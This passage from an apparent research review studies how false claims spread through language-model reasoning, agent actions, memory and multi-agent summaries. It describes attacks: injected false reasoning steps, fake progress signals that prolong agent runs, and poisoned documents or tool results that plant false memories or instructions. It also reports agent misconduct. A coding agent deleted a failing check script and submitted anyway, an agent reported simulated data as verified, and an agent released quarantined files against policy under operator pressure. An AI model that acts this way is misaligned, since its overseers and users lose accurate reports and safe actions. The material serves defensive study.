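*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looked for snowballing in the newer Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It measured how often a model made an unsupported claim right after another unsupported claim, and how often it made one right after a supported claim. The first rate was 1.28 times the second in the smallest model and 2.85 times in the largest. Some of this difference reflects the topic, because a model that knows little about a subject will make unsupported claims throughout. Among responses that contained both kinds of claim, the ratios were lower and ranged from 1.08 to 1.71.

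These ratios show an association, which may arise because some parts of a response are harder than others. Larger models may have higher ratios because they make fewer errors after supported claims, not because each error does more harm. For example, a model that errs after 20 per cent of its unsupported claims and 10 per cent of its supported ones has a ratio of 2. A worse model, with rates of 40 and 30 per cent, has a ratio of only 1.33.

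### Mistakes that make further mistakes more likely

Testing whether earlier mistakes cause later ones requires changing the earlier text while keeping the task the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

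Each total in this task includes the one before, so one mistake makes later totals wrong even if the model makes no others. Sinha and colleagues therefore counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

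When the history contained no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100, so conversation length did not explain their errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in them. The word's number is in the dictionary, so the earlier errors gave the model no reason to look it up or add it wrongly, but they seem to have served as examples. A model that can pick up a task from a few correct demonstrations can apparently pick up errors in the same way, as Halawi and colleagues found with swapped labels.

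Qwen3 models did much better when they reasoned before each answer. With thinking mode on, their accuracy remained stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task and may weaken the tendency to continue the pattern of earlier text. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn more independently, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model can ignore those answers in this task because the earlier words are still in the context and it can recompute the total from them. An agent cannot always recompute a result, for instance if the web page it used has since changed.

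Telling the models to recheck earlier answers was less effective. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows and their accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld resemble it. These estimates come from reading descriptions of failures, without an altered history for comparison, and they acknowledge that whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of judgement. The estimates make it plausible that the effect occurs outside the adding task but don't establish how common it is.

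### Asking a model to check a wrong draft

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would avoid an error if they knew to look for one, by giving them a wrong solution and telling them to verify it. Contextual drag is the paper's term for the tendency of a wrong attempt in the context to pull later attempts towards similar errors.

The study covered 11 models and eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two sets of general and scientific questions, a test of reasoning about code, and an arithmetic puzzle. Eight models with openly available weights attempted all eight tasks, but the three commercial models attempted only the mathematics because of the cost. Each model first attempted the problems without any drafts. It then received them again with one or two wrong drafts and instructions to check each draft step by step, state whether it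 was correct, and write a complete correct solution. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so their mistakes were plausible. In a later test, the instructions stated repeatedly that the draft was incorrect.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | Problem alone | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One draft, labelled wrong |
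|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.75 | 98.75 | 95.00 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88.75 | 88.13 | 86.25 | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.75 | 67.50 | 63.13 | 76.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.25 | 43.75 | 43.75 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.00 | 41.25 | 30.00 | 48.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.88 | 17.50 | 21.25 | 17.5 |

Each model made 16 attempts at each of ten problems. One wrong draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers from 83 to 28 out of 160, and GPT-5's from 142 to 141. GPT-5 lost more on other problem sets, falling from 87.50 to 81.73 per cent on AIME 2025 and from 91.07 to 84.82 per cent on HMMT 2025, another competition. On HMMT 2024 it did slightly better with a wrong draft than without one. Wrong drafts affected the commercial models much less than most of the open ones, but still lowered some of their scores.

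AIME 2024 has 30 problems. Cheng and colleagues kept the ten on which the models that wrote the drafts had produced at least two right answers and at least two wrong ones. This suits a study of revision, since a second attempt matters most on problems that a model sometimes gets wrong, but the figures don't predict the loss on an ordinary mix of problems. Without drafts, GPT-OSS-20B solved 72.71 per cent of the full set. Repeated attempts also provide much more information about those ten problems than about others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, so its results for commercial models come from an earlier generation.

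The instruction to check the wrong draft seems to have caused part of the drop in accuracy. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B scored 58.63 per cent without a draft, 42.26 per cent with a wrong draft, and 20.54 per cent with a wrong draft and an instruction to verify it. More than half of the total drop occurred only when the instruction was included. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, the instruction raised Nemotron-32B's accuracy from 39.44 to 49.43 per cent. A developer can't assume that adding "check this carefully" to a prompt will help.

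### How a rejected draft can still shape the answer

A wrong draft might lower accuracy just by distracting the model, or it might also influence how the model solves the problem. Cheng and colleagues tested for this influence with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches meet. The *tree edit distance* between two solutions is the smallest number of items that must be added, removed or relabeled to turn one tree into the other.

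One wrong draft for making 24 from the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 8 is (8 + 4) × 3 − 6, which equals 30. The correct solution (8 + 4) × 6 ÷ 3 has the same shape and is three relabellings away: two to swap the 3 and the 6, and one to change the minus sign to a division sign. Another correct solution, 4 × 3 × (8 − 6), has a different shape and is further away.

Across the models, answers written after a wrong draft were significantly closer to it than answers written without one. The instructions had allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, which might have explained the closeness, but the difference remained when the researchers removed that permission. This shows that the models weren't starting afresh, though a solution close to a wrong draft can still be right, as in the example.

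Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove its effect either. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B recovered much of its loss when the label was added, GPT-OSS-20B's score did not change, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell further. In the Game of 24, answers given after a labelled draft were still closer to that draft than answers given without one. The main exception was MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge. Several models scored higher on it with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft, and Nemotron-32B rose from 67.2 to 80.3 per cent. This may be because the label rules out one of the options.

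Cheng and colleagues then looked only at attempts in which the model had declared the draft incorrect. In these attempts, GPT-OSS-20B solved 28.5 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 51.9 per cent alone. Nemotron-32B solved 93.3 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent alone. This selection favours attempts that were already going well, which makes Nemotron's gain less impressive and GPT-OSS-20B's loss more striking. Recognising that a draft is wrong evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep the error out of its subsequent reasoning.

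This matters for systems that repeatedly ask a model to improve its own work. When GPT-OSS-20B started each new round with its previous answer as a draft, its average accuracy declined over the rounds. Majority voting among independent attempts raised accuracy. Those attempts could still make the same mistake, but they couldn't copy it from one another. Developers can also remove wrong drafts or train a model to start over after rejecting one, but these methods have been only partly successful.

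### Errors placed inside the working

Unlike a draft, a line in the middle of unfinished working carries no warning that it may need correction. *Stepwise Reasoning Disruption Attack of LLMs* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024; later published at ACL 2025) studies an attack, called SEED, by someone who runs a service between the user and the model. The attacker supplies the first part of a solution, the model continues it, and the user sees the two parts as one piece of reasoning.

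They tested two kinds of false working, which typically made up about 60 per cent of a solution. In one, they altered figures or words in a single step. In the other, they used the opening of a solution to a slightly different problem, together with that problem's answer. The tests used 500 questions from each of several collections. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school word problems and CSQA contains multiple-choice common-sense questions. The table gives accuracy for two of the four models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

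| Model and task | No attack | One step altered | Working from a different problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MATH | 85.2% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 93.0% | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, CSQA | 73.4% | 70.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 54.1% | 40.6% | 37.0% |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 79.1% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama3-8B, CSQA | 68.0% | 59.0% | 30.2% |

A single altered step had little effect on GPT-4o's common-sense answers, but reasoning taken from a different problem halved its accuracy on those questions. This coherent but misplaced reasoning may have been so effective because a common-sense question gives the model no calculation to redo. The models were also less easily misled on problems they could solve unaided. Reasoning from a different problem changed GPT-4o's answer to 28.6 per cent of the MATH questions it had got right and 64.1 per cent of those it had got wrong.

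Once the false working exceeded a certain share of the solution, adding more made the attack less effective against GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH. Peng and colleagues suspect that a long stretch of earlier steps encourages a model to review them instead of continuing, though they did not test this directly. Asking the models to review their own reasoning reduced the attack success rate by no more than 10 per cent.

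The results for a fourth collection, MATHQA, are less reliable because some of the published figures contradict each other. For example, with one step altered, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B falls from 87.3 to 73.0 per cent. At least 16 per cent of its correct answers must therefore have become wrong, but the paper gives an attack success rate of 5.5 per cent.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to identify solutions that came from attacked prompts, it flagged only 3 per cent of its own MATH solutions with one altered step and 5 per cent of those with working from a different problem. Many of these solutions had reached the right answer anyway. It flagged more of the weaker Mistral-7B's solutions, at 22 and 38 per cent respectively.

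### One wrong digit

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, made a much smaller change. They took correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, altered between one and six digits in the results and left the steps alone. They then gave the altered reasoning to five models, presenting it as each model's own earlier thoughts. The tasks were to add a 13-digit number to a 15-digit one, multiply an eight-digit number by a seven-digit one, and solve six word problems.

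In one multiplication, the correct product was 159,973,388,714,262, and the researchers changed it to 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached a final sum of 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. Both numbers were right, and they add up to the correct product. The model had all it needed to reject the planted product, but wrote it down anyway.

The study measured how far models adopted altered digits, not the drop in accuracy across a large test. But the researchers used only problems that a model had first solved unaided, so each adoption turned a right answer into a wrong one. With one altered digit, the score is 1 if the model adopts it and 0.5 if the model resists. On the word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. Even when the prompt stated that the earlier thinking was wrong, Kimi k1.5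 and Doubao still scored 1.00. DeepSeek-R1 improved to 0.83 and o1 to 0.50, but o3-mini worsened to 0.75.

These scores rest on very few cases, so the changes after the warning could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1 stopped without a final answer on three of the six word problems, which left only three to score. The study is best read as showing that the failure can happen in models built to reason.

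It suggests that the error spreads because the model skips a check. A model that redoes the calculation and compares the results should need more time than it did at first. On the word problems, o3-mini took longer after reading the altered reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 took much less time. Models were also better at noticing the error when more digits were wrong, so a falsehood that is almost right may be more dangerous than one that is far off.

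More reasoning doesn't always correct an error. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that long reasoning can strengthen a false claim through flawed reflection. Even when they intervened at the point where the error began, the later reasoning often continued as before. If a model has restated a false figure several times, correcting the first mention leaves the other copies in the context.

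### Must small errors compound?

According to a well-known argument, long reasoning is bound to fail because even unrelated errors accumulate. If each step is correct with probability *p* and the steps are independent, a run of *t* steps is free of error with probability *p*ᵗ, or about 37 per cent for 100 steps at 99 per cent accuracy. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made an argument of this kind in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

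Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula gives grounds for optimism. The number of steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to *s* is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For an even chance of success, *H* is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. This small improvement in per-step accuracy makes a task ten times as long feasible.

Both versions assume that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Self-conditioning contradicts the first assumption, and in models that answer without reasoning it makes errors more likely than the formula implies. The second assumption matters more, because the formula gives the chance of making no errors, which equals the chance of success only if every error is permanent. People make many small errors in a long calculation and still get the right answer because they catch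 most of them.

On the adding task, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If it never corrected itself, it must have made only about one error per 10,000 steps, but its error rate could have been much higher if it did. The final totals don't show whether it corrected itself.

A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, shows what correction can do. Suppose a line of reasoning is either sound or corrupted. At each step, sound reasoning becomes corrupted with probability *a*, and corrupted reasoning recovers with probability *c*. If *x*ₙ is the chance that the reasoning is corrupted after *n* steps, then

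*x*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *c*) *x*ₙ + *a* (1 − *x*ₙ).

The first term is the chance that it was corrupted and failed to recover, and the second is the chance that it was sound and has just gone wrong. Over many steps, *x*ₙ settles at *a* / (*a* + *c*). If the reasoning is certainly corrupted at the start because the model has adopted a planted falsehood, then

*x*ₙ = *a* / (*a* + *c*) + [*c* / (*a* + *c*)] (1 − *a* − *c*)ⁿ.

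With *a* = 0.01, the results are as follows.

| Chance of recovery per step (*c*) | Corrupted after 10 steps, falsehood adopted at the start | Corrupted after 10 steps, sound at the start | Corrupted in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 8% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The first row shows the compounding argument, in which every line of reasoning eventually fails. With any chance of recovery, the risk levels off instead. The effect of the planted falsehood is the gap between the second and third columns, which is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *c* at each step. At *c* = 0.05, the gap takes about 11 steps to halve, so a short task may end before the model recovers. At *c* = 0.5, it halves in about one step.

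Real reasoning differs from this picture, mostly in ways that make the outcome worse. Self-conditioning implies that *a* rises as errors accumulate. The planted text usually stays in the context, so a model that has recovered can adopt it again. Contextual drag suggests a state between sound and corrupted, in which a model has rejected an error but still reasons less well because of it. None of these experiments measured *a* or *c* directly, so the table shows how the outcome depends on recovery, not the risk for any particular system.

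The chance of recovery also depends on what the model can check. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to expose a wrong step, and a capable model can solve it again. An agent whose only source for the payment terms is the false note has nothing to check the note against. It can go over its reasoning 50 times and find the July balance correct each time, so *c* is close to zero however capable the model is. Adding the signed contract to the context would raise *c* only if the agent compared the two documents.

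## Following a falsehood through an agent's actions and memory

An agent that has read a false note can open the accounts, rerun the forecast or write to the supplier, and each action adds new text to its context. Sometimes this text makes the falsehood look better supported, when it should help expose it, because the agent's own earlier actions have changed what it finds.

### How an action can seem to confirm the belief behind it

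An agent reads its context, acts, and then reads the result as part of a longer context. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, write this down for agents that search for documents. If *M*ₜ is the agent's working memory at step *t* and *o*ₜ is the result of its action, then

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {*o*ₜ},

which means that the result is simply added to what was there. The agent's interim conclusions enter in the same way, and the next action depends on the whole collection. Nothing in the formula separates an independent observation from a result that the agent itself brought about.

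In the cash forecast, the agent reads the false note and enters 30 August as the due date. The accounting software confirms that it saved the change, but not that the date is correct. When the agent later opens the record, it finds 30 August there, and the date appears to come from the company's accounts. The agent now seems to have two sources that agree, although one is a copy of the other. If the supplier sends a reminder on 10 July, the agent might dismiss it as a mistake and reply that nothing is due until the end of August, and that reply would also go into the file.

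Agents make this kind of error without an attacker. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which an agent looks up values and fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished (37 per cent), the grid contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as set.

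In another experiment, the researchers made the confirmation itself false. They used AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications, and paused each run just after an action that should have changed the database. They varied whether the software's message reported success or failure, and whether the database had actually changed. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the run. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

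| State of the database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change made | 49% | 38% |

A false report of success lowered performance by 17 percentage points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. The researchers controlled both the message and the database, so the false reports caused these drops. The messages' wording may explain part of the effect, because the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, while the success messages were the applications' ordinary replies. In six of the eight models tested, the message's effect clearly depended on the state of the database.

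After a false report of success, the agents repeated the request in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent when the change had really been made, so they didn't simply trust the message. A false report of failure could lead an agent to repeat an action that had already worked, such as making a payment. In tasks where the original action added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 per cent of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4 per cent after a true report of success.

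### Contrary evidence that changes nothing

The loop also brings in evidence against a false belief. In 68 of the failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), or 72 per cent, such evidence appeared before the failure became visible. Agents acted on it in only seven of these runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

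Some agents responded to signs of trouble, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but none of the 34 responses completely removed the faulty state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agent fell back into the same loop in another form. The study covers only failures, so it leaves out agents that noticed the evidence and recovered. Contradictions are also easier to spot for a researcher who already knows that the run failed.

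An agent may even delete the evidence of its mistake. In a case from *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a coding agent ran a script to check its fix. The output showed that the bug remained, but the agent took it as a sign of success, deleted the script and submitted its work.

Whether an agent openly challenges a claim also depends on the claim's label. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed identical wrong claims in school-level mathematics problems under different roles. Agents explicitly rejected a claim far more often when it was labeled as user, tool or memory text than as their own thought. The change of label didn't make their final answers more accurate, because they often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Still, an agent may be less likely to openly challenge a conclusion it drew from a false note than the note itself.

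### When a finished task looks unfinished

An agent usually decides for itself when to stop, based on the same context as its other decisions. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when outside content misstates the agent's progress. They wrote ten kinds of false signal that made a finished task look unfinished, and tried them on eight models with 60 tasks from GAIA. On average, agents took 2.33 times as many steps with the false signals as without them.

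| Model | Average increase in steps | Least effective signal | Most effective signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1.31× | 1.00× | 1.72× |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.73× | 0.89× | 2.80× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74× | 1.21× | 2.34× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95× | 1.35× | 2.74× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08× | 1.82× | 2.45× |
| GPT-4o | 3.08× | 2.34× | 4.57× |
| Grok-4 | 3.36× | 2.11× | 4.37× |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50× | 3.08× | 4.13× |

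These averages come from the paper's detailed results and do not match its text, which describes GPT-4o as the most affected model and Gemini 3 Pro as the least. The models also differed in which signals affected them. Some signals nearly tripled the number of steps Kimi-K2-Thinking took, while with others it took slightly fewer than usual. A test with only one kind of false signal could therefore make a vulnerable model look safe.

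Tasks with a clear test of completion, such as mathematics problems, were more resistant than open-ended research. This fits the earlier point that recovery depends on what a model can check. When Xu and colleagues automatically tailored the signals to each model and task, the average rose to 3.57 times as many steps.

The tools in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers measured the number of steps instead of the quality of the answers. The agents may have kept working because they believed the task was incomplete, but they may also have treated the signal as an instruction, and the number of steps doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the owner pays for the extra steps, and each one adds text that the agent has to process in later steps.

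### The three stages of a false memory

A session's context normally disappears when the session ends, but many assistants save facts and preferences for later. A falsehood must pass through three stages to cause harm through this memory. The system first saves it (*writing*), then selects it from memory and adds it to the context of a later task (*retrieval*). Finally, the model relies on it in an answer or action (*use*).

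*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik, et al., 2026) measured these stages separately. In the attack it studied, someone alters a document that a user will share with an assistant, hoping the assistant will save an invented fact about the user. The attacker can't see the memory store and takes no part in later conversations. The agent tests used 200 falsehoods intended to change an agent's later actions. Half of the later tasks were close to the subject of the false memory, and half were unrelated.

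| Model | Writing | Retrieval, close tasks | Use, close tasks | Retrieval, distant tasks | Use, distant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |

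The writing figures are for models that controlled their own memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve, so the retrieval figures mostly describe that model and are nearly the same in every row. The use figures count only cases where the false memory reached the context. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 60 to 89 per cent as a retrieval rate, but its abstract and results show that this is the range for use in close tasks.

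The models differed most in how often they saved falsehoods to memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved them in these tests, yet it relied on them in 60 per cent of close tasks once they were in its context. The researchers measured this by putting false memories into the store themselves, regardless of how often a model would have saved them. A model that rarely saves falsehoods can therefore still rely on one that enters its memory another way.

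Some products use a second model, called a memory manager, to write to memory. In tests of this arrangement, the manager saw the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the altered document, so a falsehood could enter the store only if it first influenced the answer. Even so, falsehoods entered the store in 5.5 to 82.5 per cent of the agent tests, depending on the assistant. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five managers, the rate ranged from 24 to 64 per cent. An assistant's safety record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a product that pairs it with an untested manager.

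The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product saved the falsehood in 24 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked, so this shows that real products are vulnerable but not how often an attack would succeed.

### When the rates can be multiplied

Suppose that a system saves a falsehood with probability 0.80, retrieves it in a close task with probability 0.95 if it was saved, and uses it with probability 0.60 if it was retrieved. The chance that all three happen is

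0.80 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.456,

or about 46 per cent. If a distant task lowers retrieval to 0.15, the result falls to about 7 per cent. Even this is probably too high, because use also fell in distant tasks. With a use rate of 0.12, the result is 1.4 per cent. For complete attacks on distant agent tasks, Pulipaka and colleagues found rates between 0 and 5 per cent.

The rates for successive stages can be multiplied if each later rate counts only cases that passed the previous stage and all the rates describe the same kind of falsehood, task and system. The stages don't have to be independent, because rates measured this way already account for any dependence between them.

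Multiplying the rates fails when they are averages over different tasks. Suppose half the tasks are close and half are distant, with the rates above. Average retrieval is 0.55 and average use is 0.36, and multiplying these by 0.80 gives 16 per cent. But calculating the result for each kind of task and then averaging gives 24 per cent. The first result is too low because retrieval and use are high in the same tasks.

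The system has one chance to save the falsehood, and does so 80 per cent of the time. Once saved, the falsehood has a 43 per cent chance of not affecting a given close task. If the tasks are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one failure in three close tasks is therefore 0.80 × (1 − 0.43³), or 74 per cent. Calculating it from the 46 per cent chance of failure per task, as 1 − 0.544³, gives 84 per cent. That is too high because it treats the save as a separate event for each task, and the result can't exceed the 80 per cent chance that the falsehood is saved at all.

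The product of rates measured separately for each stage should also be compared with the rate for complete runs. GPT-5.4's rates in the table multiply to 79 per cent for close tasks, while the highest complete rate that Pulipaka and colleagues report for such agent tasks is 66 per cent. The two figures may cover different falsehoods or different setups for writing to memory, so the gap doesn't prove that the stages interact unexpectedly. It is still a reason to test the whole chain before relying on the multiplied rate.

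### What the memory system contributes

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five open-source memory systems using the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They added a malicious instruction to one tool result in the first session and followed its effects through a series of ordinary tasks. The table gives the results for 93 of these series, each in one field, such as banking or travel.

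| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the instruction | Later tasks in which it retrieved it | Retrievals followed by the attack | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |

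Mem0 and Graphiti had about the same share of affected tasks, but for different reasons. Mem0 extracts facts from each session before saving them, and the instruction often didn't survive this step. Graphiti almost always saved the instruction but returned short facts about how things are related instead of the full text. In one run the researchers inspected, the stored record contained the entire instruction, but the retrieved facts omitted it. A-MEM retrieves notes about whole sessions, so it returns more of the original text.

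The retrieval rate is measured over all later tasks, including those in runs where writing failed. The share of tasks affected is therefore the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate in the next column. For Mem0, this is 57 per cent times 14 per cent, or 8 per cent. Multiplying by the 61 per cent writing rate as well would count the failed writes twice.

Models acted on retrieved memories at rates of 14 to 24 per cent here, compared with 60 to 89 per cent in *Hidden in Memory*. These rates are not directly comparable, because the close tasks in *Hidden in Memory* were chosen to match the false memory, while the tasks here were ordinary work from the same field. Also, one study planted invented facts about the user, while the other planted an instruction. Neither set of figures predicts how a model would treat a false payment term.

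The attack affected more tasks in all five memory systems when its instructions were tailored to each system. With Letta, the share of retrievals that were followed by the attack rose from 24 to 64 per cent. How well a system resists a simple attack is therefore a weak guide to how well it would resist a determined attacker.

Yang and colleagues also found that the instruction spread within memory. In 18 to 40 per cent of the tasks where the agent retrieved the instruction, at least one of the retrieved entries containing it had been written or rewritten after the first session. This can happen when an agent carries out the instruction and then saves a record of doing so. In the next session, the agent may retrieve both the instruction and that record, which looks like a precedent and so falsely confirms the instruction.

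The ranking changed when the researchers filled each memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the attack. Letta retrieved the instruction in 8 per cent of later tasks, compared with 56 per cent without that history, and the attack affected none of those tasks. With Memora, the attack affected only 5 per cent of tasks but succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of runs.

### Drift inside a long conversation

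An error can persist for many turns of a long conversation without any stored memory. The wrong statement stays in the context, even when the user changes the subject, until software drops or summarises it. A falsehood in stored memory has to be retrieved, so it may do nothing for weeks and then return when a task matches it.

A falsehood in a long conversation and one in stored memory can also develop differently over time. In the adding task described earlier, accuracy fell as mistakes accumulated in the history. In the longest series in *MemoryDojo*, which had 60 sessions, the planted instruction affected fewer tasks over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it affected about 15 per cent of tasks throughout. Part of Letta's memory is included in every context, so a falsehood stored there behaves more like one in a long conversation.

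*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) offers a theory of why drift can become hard to reverse in agents that gather information over several turns. It assumes that an agent makes larger mistakes in updating its belief as that belief moves further from the truth. For example, suppose that the evidence in each turn reduces the distance from the truth by 2, while mistakes in interpreting the evidence increase it by a tenth of its current value. An agent at a distance of 10 moves to 9 and keeps getting closer to the truth, while an agent at 30 moves to 31 and keeps getting further away. The two effects balance at 20, and beyond that point even good evidence doesn't bring the agent back.

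The theory's central assumption is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how conversations drift. The adding task is better evidence, although it tested arithmetic rather than beliefs about a changing situation.

Repeated pressure from another person can also change what an agent does. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an operator told an agent that it had wrongly quarantined program files and ordered it to restore them. An unverified report described the files as safe, but company policy required confirmation from the vendor. After renewed pressure, the agent reversed its decision and had a helper agent release the files, which would stay released even if the conversation were deleted.

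### When a fresh session ends the error

Starting a new session removes an error that exists only in the old conversation, such as a false claim the user typed or a run of bad answers the model has begun to imitate. The error returns if software supplies it again from saved memory, a summary of the old session or the original document. A new session also doesn't undo a change that an earlier action made to a record. In the cash forecast, deleting the supplier's note leaves the 30 August date in the accounts and removes the text that might have made someone question it.

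In a related test, Pakhomov and colleagues froze 319 runs of the grid task after an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history in different ways, and had a second agent continue. They measured how many of the next two or three unfinished squares ended up correct.

The second agent got 50 per cent right when the history was unedited. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66 per cent, while a note of the same length without useful information made almost no difference. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the first agent appeared to have entered the correct value, but they left the wrong value in the grid. This lowered the score from 50 to 44 per cent, even though the history now contained the correct value.

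An agent that reads a clean history may see no reason to revisit the square. This explains at most part of the loss, since most of it came from other squares. The note also came from the user and made clear that work remained, so truth wasn't the only difference between it and the rewritten history. The experiment tested only two models, both continuing work that other models had begun. It used a falsified history rather than an empty one, so a fresh session might do better or worse.

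For the cash forecast, a fresh session will give the right advice only after someone has removed the note, restored 1 July as the due date and run the forecast again. If the agent also saved the 90-day terms in its memory, someone has to correct that entry and any later ones based on it.

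## Following a falsehood from one agent to another

Companies often split an agent's work among several models, because a cheap model can read a hundred files for much less than an expensive one. In a common arrangement, an *orchestrator* plans the task and hands parts of it to *sub-agents*, which work in their own contexts and send back reports. Suppose the cash-forecast agent sends a cheaper sub-agent to read the supplier's file. The sub-agent finds the false note and reports that the payment terms are 90 days. The orchestrator never opens the file, so nothing in its context shows that the figure came from an unsigned note, or that the same file holds a signed contract with different terms.

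### What a summary leaves out

Summaries lose this kind of detail even without an attacker. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. On average, about nine survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

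The city's name always survived, and the sums of money usually did. Half of the quotations, percentages and hedges were lost within one to three steps. In the original article, a councilman who opposed the plan argued that the budget was "likely to increase". Without the hedge and the speaker, his prediction can read as a fact about the budget.

Relaying can also make a claim sound less certain. In a second experiment, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, they had all settled near 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, so the cautious texts had become firmer and the most assertive ones milder. At the end of such a chain, a reader can't use tone to tell a guess from an established fact, and a wild claim may sound measured. The study used one model and far more steps than most real systems use, but losses in the early steps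 would matter in a short chain too.

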